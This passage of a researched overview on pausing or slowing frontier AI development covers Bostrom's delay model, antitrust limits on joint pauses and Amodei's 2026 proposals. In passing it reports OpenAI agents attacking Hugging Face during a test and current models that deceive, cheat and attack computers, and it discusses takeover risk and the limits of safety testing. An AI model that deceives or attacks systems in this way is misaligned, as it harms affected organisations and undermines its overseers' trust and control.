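| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is slow, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the risk is very high, and if it is fast, waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence is much better or if the old, sick and poor are given more weight.

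Combining his assumptions with the two-developer model makes pauses look much worse. With risks of 10 and 30 percent, a year's pause is worthwhile only if the careful developer's chance of being first, originally 80 percent, stays above 79.5 percent. With risks of 10 and 12 percent, the pause isn't worthwhile even if that chance stays at 80 percent.

But this comes largely from assuming a constant death rate. A rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan but exaggerates how many people die in the next year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Using that rate for the year of the pause lowers the two break-even chances to about 71 and 36 percent. Deaths from waiting then add modestly to the case against a one-year pause, though they matter more for a delay of decades.

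In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the standpoint Bostrom takes. Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, and his 2003 paper found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. In his current analysis, Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and writes that the analysis implies no particular policy. Häggström calls this a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

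Häggström complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

Bostrom's formula can still be useful to someone who accepts these objections, but with very different inputs. Anyone who gives future generations much weight should count extinction as far worse than the loss of eight billion lives, which makes the best delay much longer.

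### What changes if AI arrives later

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts a lower risk of AI takeover in the later worlds, because more people and money will have gone into safety. But people in AI safety would probably have less influence over the leading projects in those worlds. They have close ties to today's front-runners, but by 2045 the field will be more crowded, a government may be in charge, and the leading project may well be Chinese.

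Part of the advantage that a pause is supposed to waste would therefore disappear anyway if progress were slow. Forethought nevertheless prefers 2035 to 2027. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over, and put the value for 2035 at 29 and 54 percent above that for 2027. If the takeover risk in 2027 is 14 percent, 2035 would still be the better date unless its own takeover risk were above 33 percent by the lower estimate, or 44 percent by the higher one.

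The gain from waiting does not continue indefinitely. Both researchers rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more power by 2045. One rated 2045 so low that 2027, with its 14 percent takeover risk, would be better than 2045 with none.

Forethought calls this a rough note, and its researchers say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The comparison also applies only loosely to a pause, because the effect of a delay depends on its cause. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, later progress will probably be slow too, whereas a pause may leave unused computing power that makes later progress faster.

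### Spending the lead at the end

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have a system that could become superintelligent, then pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to make moderate progress before that point, because nobody can study the system yet. Once it exists, he expects the research to advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and more slowly after that.

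A developer could use its lead for such a pause. Suppose the careful developer finishes three months ahead and uses the time to cut its risk from 10 to 6 percent, while the other developer's risk stays at 30 percent. If it launches just before the other catches up, its chance of being first is still 80 percent, and the total risk is 10.8 percent. That is lower than the total risk after the successful year-long pause in the first example.

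Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also proposes basing the launch decision on test results instead of setting a date in advance. In his model, a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe fails 20 percent of its tests. If its risk didn't change between tests, it would pass three in a row 51 percent of the time. A system with half the risk would do so 73 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk less than 1 percent of the time. Such tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a fairly risky system from a safer one.

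A late pause is risky because leads are short and a developer may overestimate its own. In the example, the pause does harm if the careful developer's chance of being first drops below 67 percent. Models can also do damage before release, and a late pause would come too late to prevent it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

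Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. A national pause that exempts military work may move AI development out of public view. A temporary halt may become permanent because people keep finding reasons to extend it. He adds that a failed campaign could still do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

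### Stopping together

A joint pause needs rules for when the companies stop and when they start again. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by Felstead (2026), describes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed for this purpose:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others.
3. The other developers stop work on similar models.
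4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step protects a careful developer's position. Without it, the company with the most thorough tests would stop most often, and its competitors would gain from its honesty.

A joint pause may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they generally condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause appears to be an agreement of this type, since competitors would be agreeing to stop making products.

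Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to monitored pauses that prevent catastrophes, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

A pause's legal risk depends on its design and tends to be highest for the designs most likely to work. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also no reason to trust that the others will stop. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties is more credible but carries more legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between.

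Felstead wants the competition authorities to say when they would tolerate such a pause. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, but the FTC chair's later remark about "moat digging" suggests that companies shouldn't expect a generous answer. A law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon.

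*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter that offers another way to cooperate. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. In the first example, a similar promise from the less careful developer would guarantee that the careful one finished first, which would cut the total risk from 14 to 10 percent without a pause. But OpenAI would have to agree that a rival qualified for its help.

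### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

The July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Altman took a milder position, saying society might need time to harden itself against new capabilities.

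*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

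Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew how to use the time. Models were so weak that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

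That is longer than any lead he claims for American companies. Unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he needs China to slow down too, or the United States to lengthen its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models.

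These aims partly conflict. With export controls, the United States would lose less by slowing down, but China would have less reason to join a slowdown that helps keep it behind. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Grace points out, however, that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries do so. By late 2026 the two governments had taken the much smaller step of setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

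Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei, but Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

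Another objection is that a coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to regulate itself.

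### A speed limit that exempts safety work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about the lead. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since his answer would show whether he opposes a pause only because he fears losing the race.

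Amodei proposes a law with five elements. The fullest outline is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Developers would assess risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
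- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

The waiting period is the part that slows everyone down. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow a developer that produces a new frontier model every six months by at most 25 to 33 percent, and less in practice because people could keep working with older models. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would slow the same developer by about 7 percent. An American law would treat American companies alike. But under the 60-to-90-day wait, a Chinese developer that kept its old pace without help from American progress would gain up to three or four months a year. At that rate, it could close a gap of 6 to 12 months in one and a half to four years.

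This kind of wait can lower risk faster than a complete halt because it exempts safety work. If that work cut the careful developer's risk to 7 percent and the other's to 24 percent in a year, the break-even chance in the first example would fall from 68 to 59 percent. The 24 percent figure assumes that the careful developer shares its results.

Six METR researchers have worked at Anthropic as independent evaluators since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi reports that companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

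Releases showed little sign of a general slowdown by early December. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, before Amodei announced that its next training run would start late. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to the plan, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who worries that large companies will write rules only they can afford to follow and that nobody will control the regulator.

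Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay, and its newly listed shares rose about 5 percent on the day of the announcement. A safety law may be more likely to pass in the Congress that meets in January 2027, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump can veto it.
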